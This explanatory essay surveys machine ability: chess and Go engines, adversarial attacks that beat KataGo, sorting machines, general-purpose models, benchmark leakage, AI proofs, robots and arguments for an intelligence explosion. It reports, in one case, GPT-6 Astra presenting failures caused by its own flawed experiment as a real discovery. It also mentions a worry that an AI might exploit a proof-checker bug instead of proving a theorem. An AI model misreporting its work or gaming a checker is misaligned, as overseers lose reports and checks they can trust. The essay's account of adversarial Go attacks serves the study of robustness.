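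Chess players measure such differences with the Elo system. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 800 points,

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻²) = 1 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.99.

The stronger player should therefore score about 99 points in 100 games, for instance with 98 wins and two draws. The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. AlphaZero scored 574.5 out of 1,000 in the rematch, which corresponds to a gap of only about 52 rating points. It was clearly better than Stockfish, but the two were much closer in strength to each other than either was to any person.

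The best chess programs are now rated far above the best human players. Magnus Carlsen leads the human list for December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the programs have. Under the Elo formula, this gap of 749 to 861 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 98.7 to 99.3 per cent against Carlsen.

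That calculation isn't legitimate, though, because people earn their ratings by playing people, and programs earn theirs in a separate pool by playing other programs. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. The level of a rating also depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, which Banks (2026) posted for a group of volunteer testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, though both lists cover games from shuffled starting positions. Nobody seriously doubts that Stockfish would beat Carlsen easily, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

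Ratings within one pool of players are more informative. On the Computer Chess Index, at the middle of its three time limits, Stockfish rose from 3289 points in February 2018 to 3605 in April 2022, then only to 3627 by January 2026. The game itself may limit how high ratings can go. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and the more often strong programs draw, the harder it is for a better one to gain a higher rating. If programs are near that limit, it is far above the best human players.

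### Is it only faster calculation?

The objection that these machines merely calculate more than people do is roughly right for Deep Blue but less true of AlphaZero. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and made up for this by better judging which lines were worth examining. Its advantage over people was still partly a matter of quantity, since a human grandmaster examines far fewer positions, perhaps hundreds for a whole decision.

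Go programs allow a cleaner comparison, because one can switch off the search. KataGo, a strong program with public code that also learned by self-play, then chooses each move from its neural network's output without looking ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that it still plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe, who would normally think ahead. The network has evidently learned a lot about Go, and adding search raises its play well above the human level.

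These networks learn some of what human players already know. AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although the network had not been trained on human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction c in the network's internal activity such that

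c·z⁺ ≥ c·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Such a direction might represent AlphaZero's reason for preferring the line. Schut and colleagues kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system learn, and if it carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. In one position, most players would press the attack on the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose its moves more often in new puzzles built on the same concepts.

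The study is good evidence that part of AlphaZero's superiority was knowledge that the best human players lacked and could learn, although it tested only four people and measured their agreement with AlphaZero rather than their results in real games. This fits Deutsch's view that people can in principle understand any idea. But AlphaZero had the ideas first, and learning a few of them doesn't make a person play as well as it does.

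### How an amateur's trick beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses, and it could use KataGo's network to predict replies. With about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win 97 per cent of games against KataGo set to play better than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

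The attacker is a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The trick worked even when he let KataGo start with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

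The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. The Elo formula can't describe this cycle, because it implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. "Superhuman" in Go therefore means superhuman against opponents who play more or less normally. Other self-taught programs have had odd gaps. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, which beat top professionals, often misjudged "ladders", a pattern that novices learn.

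KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new attackers could get round the defence. One used a bigger ring and won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps a move.

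Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender took 512 search steps a move. The same attacker won only 4 per cent when the defender took 4,096 steps, so the defence helped, but the attacker from the last round still won 42 per cent when the defender took 65,536.

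Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The transformer version lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted attacker. The type of network is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, and they suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never see the strange positions it misjudges.

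The contest was unequal in that the attacker had practised thousands of times against an exact copy of KataGo's network, an advantage no human champion has to face. People may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had the means to find. But a person who lost to the same trick twice would start to watch for it, whereas KataGo's network stays the same from game to game unless someone retrains it.

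KataGo's weakness shows that a system can be very strong on average, even in a world as small and closed as a Go board, and still lack dependable judgement in unusual situations. A superintelligence that met Bostrom's definition would need such judgement in nearly every field, including when people were trying to fool it. The weakness doesn't show that reliable machines are impossible, because human amateurs handle the rings correctly, which means that some physical system can.

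### Sorting grain and rubbish

Games attract most of the attention, but machines also surpass people at much duller work. Food companies use optical sorters to remove discoloured kernels, stones and other unwanted material from grain. A typical machine works like this:

1. A vibrating tray spreads the grain into a thin layer and feeds it down a chute or along a belt.
2. Cameras record each kernel as it passes, usually from both sides. Some also measure infrared light, which people can't see.
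3. A computer compares the kernel's colour, shape or infrared reflection with limits that an operator has set, or runs a classifier trained on examples.
4. If the kernel fails, a valve releases a puff of air at the moment it passes the nozzle and knocks it out of the stream.

If the kernels move at three metres a second and the nozzle is six centimetres beyond the camera, the machine has only 20 milliseconds to decide and act.

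A wheat kernel weighs about 40 milligrams, so a tonne contains roughly 25 million. A machine that sorts one tonne an hour must inspect nearly 7,000 kernels a second. A person inspecting one kernel a second without sleeping would need about 290 days for the same tonne.

A fast sorter can still miss bad kernels or reject good ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of the kernels in that tonne are bad. A sorter that removes 95 per cent of the bad kernels and 0.5 per cent of the good ones would cut the number of bad kernels from 250,000 to 12,500, but it would also throw away about 124,000 good ones. An operator can set stricter limits to catch more bad kernels, but the sorter then wastes more good grain. The puff of air that removes a kernel also tends to carry off its neighbours, so plants often run the rejected grain through again.

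A sorting machine checks all the grain, whereas an inspector can only check samples. Given a handful of grain and plenty of time, though, a trained inspector may well judge individual kernels better than the machine. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that includes grain inspectors among the professions with real expertise.

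Robots in recycling plants do a harder version of the job. An overhead camera films a moving belt of mixed rubbish, and a neural network trained on labelled pictures locates the objects and identifies their materials. The software chooses an object and a place to grip it, then calculates where the object will be when the robot's arm reaches it. The arm lifts the object with a suction cup or a claw and drops it into the right container.

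A robotic arm handles one object at a time, as a person does, so its advantage in speed is much smaller than an optical sorter's. Objects that are crushed, dirty or partly hidden cause mistakes, and a suction cup can lose its grip. Manufacturers' advertised pick rates are weak evidence of actual performance, because they may include failed picks and give a maximum rather than an average over a shift. The arm's more dependable advantages are that it can work through the night without tiring and that needles in the rubbish don't injure it.

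Sorting machines beat people mainly through speed and endurance, and sometimes through better senses, since infrared sensors can distinguish plastics that look identical to us. They show no special insight into grain or rubbish. This kind of superiority can be worth a lot of money, and a superintelligence would presumably have it too, but even thousands of these machines would be no closer to discovering anything.

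### What follows from one superhuman skill

Chess is a good test of whether human performance marks a natural limit. People have studied the game for centuries, and its best players start as children and practise for most of their lives. If people had reached the limit of any difficult intellectual skill, chess would be a likely candidate. Machines now play it far better than any person, so the best human performance can't always be the best possible.

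Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, leave no room for improvement. Intelligence doesn't help anyone pick the winning numbers in a fair lottery. AI Impacts adds everyday tasks such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number, where people already get most of the possible value. For a machine to far exceed people in virtually all fields, most fields must leave room to do much better than people, as Go does. The results from board games don't prove that they do, but it seems plausible for fields such as medicine, engineering and mathematics, where the best people still make mistakes and leave problems unsolved.

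They are even weaker evidence that one machine could do all these things. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for half a century and still can't do anything else. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that spreadsheets are superhuman in speed and accuracy but no "smarter" at adding than a person, because a correct sum is correct however one gets it. Chess programs do find better answers than people, but Stockfish has gained more than 300 rating points since 2018 without acquiring any skill outside chess.

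AlphaZero is harder to classify. *Learning to Play* says it was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong, since it used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that plays chess can't play Go. In 2018 Silver and colleagues acknowledged that systems that master a specific skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

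The method also depends on conditions that most work doesn't offer. AlphaZero needs an indisputable result, millions of quick attempts, and exact rules that let it search ahead and play against itself. Diplomats, for example, can't negotiate a treaty a million times to learn which opening offer works best.

This makes the list of machine victories a biased sample. Machines tended to overtake people first in fields with stable rules and quick, clear feedback, and Shanteau's list suggests that people become experts in the same kind of field. It includes chess masters and grain inspectors among those who perform well, and court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly, partly because they often don't learn whether they were right. A machine might match the poor performers fairly easily, but it would have the same trouble learning to do better.

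There can be room for improvement even when feedback is poor. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. In the first year, the best amateurs had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The analysts evidently hadn't reached the limit of what anyone could predict. But the amateurs improved through habits of reasoning that they could apply to any question, which a chess program lacks.

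To avoid the problem of generality by building a separate superhuman machine for every task, somebody would have to list the tasks in advance, find a source of feedback for each, and build another machine to decide which one to use in a new situation. People don't need such a list, because they can learn a job that didn't exist when they were born. General-purpose models, which learn many kinds of task in a single network, are a more direct test of whether machines can learn unforeseen tasks too.

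## Is machine ability becoming general?

Chess programs and grain sorters each do one kind of work, and AlphaZero needed a separate neural network for each game it played. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, can write software, prove theorems and plan a business with a single network. Whether this breadth amounts to general intelligence depends on where the abilities come from and how well they carry over to work that nobody trained the model to do.

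### How companies train a general-purpose model

A model's abilities come from two kinds of training and from the time and tools it has when someone uses it:

1. **Prediction.** Developers cut an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads the start of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error

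   L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

   where x_t is the token that really came next and T is the number of tokens. If the network gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent, its error on that token is about 2.3. At 90 per cent, the error is about 0.1.
2. **Reinforcement.** The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program or some other grader scores each one. Training then moves the weights in the direction

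   Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log p(y_i),

   where y_i is an attempt, r_i is its score, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ log p(y_i) is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one for 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.
3. **Time and tools.** A network does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, so it can work harder on a problem only by writing more tokens. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps, drop the ones that fail and try others. They can also search the web and run programs.

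Nobody has to tell the network which subjects to learn. Its training text includes worked sums, translations, computer programs and legal arguments, and the network predicts each of these better if it can do some of what the writer did. To predict the last line of a worked sum, it has to either do the sum or have memorized the answer.

Reinforcement resembles AlphaZero's self-play because results, rather than human examples, determine what the network learns. But a language model can't start from random output the way AlphaZero started from random moves, because random typing almost never proves a theorem, while nearly every game between bad players has a winner. If all eight attempts fail, every term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. Training the model to predict text first makes some of its early attempts good enough to learn from.

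A model can do a very large amount of work on one problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

### Many skills, or the ability to learn new ones?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI, the same model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, analyse scientific data, and build and test a website. So a single machine can now master more than one task.

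A more careful version of the objection, still unresolved, is that a model might have thousands of separate skills, each learned from its own kind of example, and yet be unable to learn a new one as people do. Testing this requires giving the model tasks that its developers didn't foresee.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking an AI model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model studied the code of two apps made for the keyboard and learned from it how to light the keys and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games that worked on the first try.

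The keyboard example is a single case, but ARC-AGI-3 tests the same kind of ability systematically. It is a set of small interactive games whose rules and aims the player has to discover by playing. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 per cent on it, which is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on new material. However, the games are short and are played entirely on a screen.

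### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI measures breadth with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests, including tests of mathematics, programming, scientific knowledge and puzzle-solving. A simple average would not work, because old models never took the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch instead fits a curve to all the results at once:

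score of model m on test b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the test's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two models that share no tests can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never played each other. This method is called benchmark stitching, and Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound way to extrapolate from mixed sets of models and tests.

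Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it later that month. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The scale has no natural zero and no mark for human performance, so a score of 174 doesn't by itself show how these models compare with people.

The index also treats ability as a single quantity, which Kelly would reject. Splitting it by subject is one way to see how much ability varies. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is about five months of progress. So the best models are fairly even across things that are easy to test, and the bigger differences are between those things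 and the rest of what people do.

### Did the models already have the answers?

High scores mean little if a model saw the questions and answers during training. Landgrebe and Smith make this objection, and their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. Top models scored near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 problems, and companies routinely quoted the score when they released a model.

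In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected repairs that worked. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

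Memorised solutions raise a score, while tests that reject correct repairs lower it, so only the first finding is evidence that the scores were inflated, though Landgrebe and Smith treat both as such. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score (500 − 82) ÷ 500, or about 84 per cent. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't describe the whole set, because the auditors deliberately looked at problems that the model kept failing.

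Their comparison with SWE-bench Pro, which draws on code that isn't publicly available, is stronger evidence. When it was released, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored more than 70 per cent on the Verified set. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gap arose partly because the new tasks were longer and harder.

They also cite a study in which some commercial models could fill in incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions. A model would be very unlikely to do that without having seen the questions before. A review of 55 other studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks in all circumstances. Companies can also improve their rankings without leaks. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best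 result.

This is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores, and any single score on an old public test, but it doesn't explain well how machines have solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

### Theorems that nobody could have leaked

Epoch AI has built a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a computer program that can check a proposed solution. OpenAI has bought access to those programs, so it can test as many guesses as it likes, but it still has to find a correct solution.

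Much larger results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 per cent were solved in special cases. Forty-two per cent had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

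The model tried about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. It made progress on roughly 9 per cent and fully solved about 6 per cent.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which ζ is zero has a real part of exactly ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Below 10¹², for instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for their number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. It gives a similar guarantee for larger numbers, however large.

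Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so nobody has read it through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
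- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was that same statement.
- Several independent programs checked the proof itself.

The last check matters because a bug in a checker could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept false proofs, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

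A count over a fixed list of problems is more useful than a few famous successes, which are easy to cherry-pick. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them and records when each of the top 100 was resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

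The number of mentions measures a problem's fame rather than its difficulty, and companies had good reason to aim their models at famous problems. But mathematicians had been working on the same problems for decades. djbinder also tested whether AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 out of 372.

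So leaked answers don't explain these results. The models learned their methods from published mathematics, as every mathematician does. How much of the work the machine did matters more. Alpöge guided Claude with expert knowledge for months, so the Riemann proof shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

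In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) argue that these proofs are worth much less than they appear, because a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read it, criticised it and put it to use, and hundreds of unreadable manuscripts will use up the attention this requires. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. DeMillo and Lipton may be right about what is good for mathematics, but a machine's ability to find correct proofs doesn't depend on whether anyone reads them.

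However, a computer can check whether a proof is valid, just as it can check who won a game of Go. This makes mathematics ideal for reinforcement learning, but it also means that even a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that machines can do work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

### Language models with bodies

Physical work was long the clearest example of something language models couldn't do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

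GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 episodes. With so few episodes, luck could shift that figure by about ten points either way. The result is remarkable for a model whose training began with text, but it is far below what a person would manage, and a simulation leaves out much that goes wrong with real motors and objects.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares systems across several robot benchmarks. On five that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground, which sells such evaluations, says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

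The results of another contest were less impressive. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that four leading language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space. All four lost to it at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but couldn't lift it because its grip was so awkward. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently make the movement, but it hadn't applied the common sense to use the handles before the hint.

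### What the best models still do badly

The gap between test scores and ordinary work is easiest to see in offices. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff gave models their own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces.

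The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer models at the top of the Capabilities Index didn't meet the standard for employees either.

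Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. When the index came out, the best system met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, an older model than Fable 5.2.

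These standards are higher than the definition of AGI requires. A typical person couldn't produce an architect's drawings either, and would fail most of the Remote Labor Index. Current models already exceed a typical person at a great many cognitive tasks. But a typical person who joined an architect's office would become more useful over the first year, and current models are weak at this kind of learning on the job.

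Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed. Anything it learns during a job is in the text in front of it or in notes it saves and rereads. This works easily for a short job, but over months the notes have to hold everything an employee would absorb through practice, including things nobody thinks to write down. RoboColiseum showed how much depends on such records. A model put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a history of its own actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

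Long-running plans suffer too. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, covering which local parks and waterworks were getting money, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Such a plan from a team of MBA students would have impressed Mollick. But the model assumed the systems needed to keep the business going would be easy to create, and they weren't in place when he stopped the experiment.

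Mollick found a subtler fault when he asked a model for a website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model did not notice the problems in its own work. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He calls this uneven ability "Jagged AGI", and his definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

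### Closing gaps or a missing ingredient?

These gaps may only be places where progress has been slower. A few years ago, critics mocked language models for failing to multiply long numbers reliably. Epoch's staff have already dropped the task of making a basic chart from their tests, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and they now partly automate it. A long standstill doesn't prove much either. Playground found no measurable progress from August 2025 to August 2026 on robot tasks that need precision, and then the leading system's odds of success on Playground's scale rose 21-fold in three months.

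On the other reading, the models lack something that people have, and developers are compensating for it one task at a time. The pattern of success fits this quite well. Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and slower where quality is a matter of judgement. People can get better at a job without anyone rebuilding them, but gaps in machine ability often close because a company has trained a new model or engineers have written better software around an old one. The Center for AI Safety's newer results, for example, used both newer models and stronger supporting software.

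Candidates for the missing ingredient include learning continually from experience, recognizing when one's own work is bad, and forming new abstractions instead of recombining old ones. Genewein and colleagues think that models could overcome a shortage of good training text by learning from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world, but that present methods might also reach their limits by the end of the decade.

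The robot results are some evidence against the idea that an ingredient is missing, because nobody could have prepared a language model for each new room, and the best one still beat purpose-built systems on Playground's benchmarks. Mollick's keyboard is also evidence against it. The models' failure to notice a boring website or a badly designed experiment supports the idea, since they have read a great deal about good design and good experiments. On balance, the evidence favours the view that the gaps are closing for tasks that take hours and have a clear result. There is too little evidence to say whether this is true of work that takes months and has no clear result.

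A better test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for a year without retraining it and see whether its work improves as a new employee's would. The five practice rounds in the humanoid test are a very small version of this. If the model stopped improving after a week while the employee didn't, the model would indeed lack something. That would weaken the case for reaching AGI with bigger versions of today's models. It wouldn't show that AGI is out of reach, because the employee's brain would have whatever the model lacked, and engineers would then know what to look for.

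## Could systems at the human level be improved beyond it?

A machine as capable as a typical person would still need improvement to become superintelligent. I. J. Good expected machines to eventually do this work themselves, since an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

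His argument starts with a machine already far beyond people, so it doesn't explain how anyone would get past the human level. Chalmers gave an explanation in his 2010 paper on the singularity, a common name for such an explosion.

### Why the method matters

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He sets the bar for AI++ at a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

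1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Soon after" means within decades, and every step assumes that no disaster or decision to stop gets in the way. The arguments from brain emulation and evolution are meant to establish that there will be AI. For the move from AI to AI+, Chalmers gives a separate argument:

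1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

A method of building intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. By definition, then, people could extend such a method and get a more intelligent system. The only open question is whether AI will come from an extendible method.

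People can reliably create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious that this method can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because once a copy behaves like the original, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulation could still help indirectly, since researchers could run the copied brains faster or in large groups, or experiment on them to learn how intelligence works.

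Engineers can try to improve a programmed or trained system by changing the program, the learning method or the training material. In 2010 Chalmers could support the claim that this works only by observing that people have improved almost every program ever written. There is better evidence now, because developers have been extending the training of neural networks for more than a decade and the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities keeps rising.

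That record doesn't show that the method will keep working above the human level. A model trained to imitate human writing might improve steadily until it matches the best writers, then stall. AlphaGo surpassed its human examples by playing against itself, and general-purpose models have surpassed theirs in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is less clear how they would do so in fields without such a check.

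A critic could reject the argument by claiming that human intelligence is the highest possible, that no easy path leads beyond it, or that our ability to build minds ends exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds none of these claims very plausible, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if any of them were true.

### Compounding gains

The step from AI+ to superintelligence uses Good's reasoning. A system that is cleverer than its makers builds a successor that is cleverer again, and so on. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, since 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107. But if each gain is only half the previous one, then

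1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so even an endless series of generations would stop about 21 per cent above where it began.

Chalmers therefore needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He offers brief evidence against them, saying that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer rather than nothing of importance.

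Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only that some ability improves itself, as better programmers might write programs that program better still, and that other abilities rise with it. He calls it an open question how many would. Present models are much better at programming and mathematics than at work that calls for judgement, so an explosion in programming ability could leave a machine short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all fields.

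A related argument is that human-level machines could make themselves faster at an accelerating rate. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes these machines two years of work at their initial speed. If they run on the faster computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, but physical limits would end the doublings long before the speed became infinite.

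### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Good's explosion is only one way past the human level. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind describe four, which developers could follow at the same time:

- Scale: developers use more computing power, bigger models and more data.
- New methods: researchers extend the present way of training models or replace it.
- Collectives: many AGI systems work together and achieve what none could alone.
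- Recursive improvement: AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

People can scale up AI systems and develop new methods without the systems' help. Showing that recursive improvement will stall therefore doesn't show that superintelligence is out of reach.

A system can improve recursively without rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvements to designs, such as better algorithms and chips, from improvements to the stock of useful data. AlphaZero improved through data, by learning from the results of its own searches while its basic design stayed the same. Groups of machines might also save resources by dividing up their work, then use those resources to add more specialists.

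The collective route relies on advantages that human organisations lack. Copies of one model can exchange information very quickly, and an artificial chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a large firm would need fewer layers of management. But present groups of AI systems gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation. If one copy has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, then fifty copies have a chance of

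1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent.

If the copy fails because it lacks some necessary idea, the other forty-nine lack it too.

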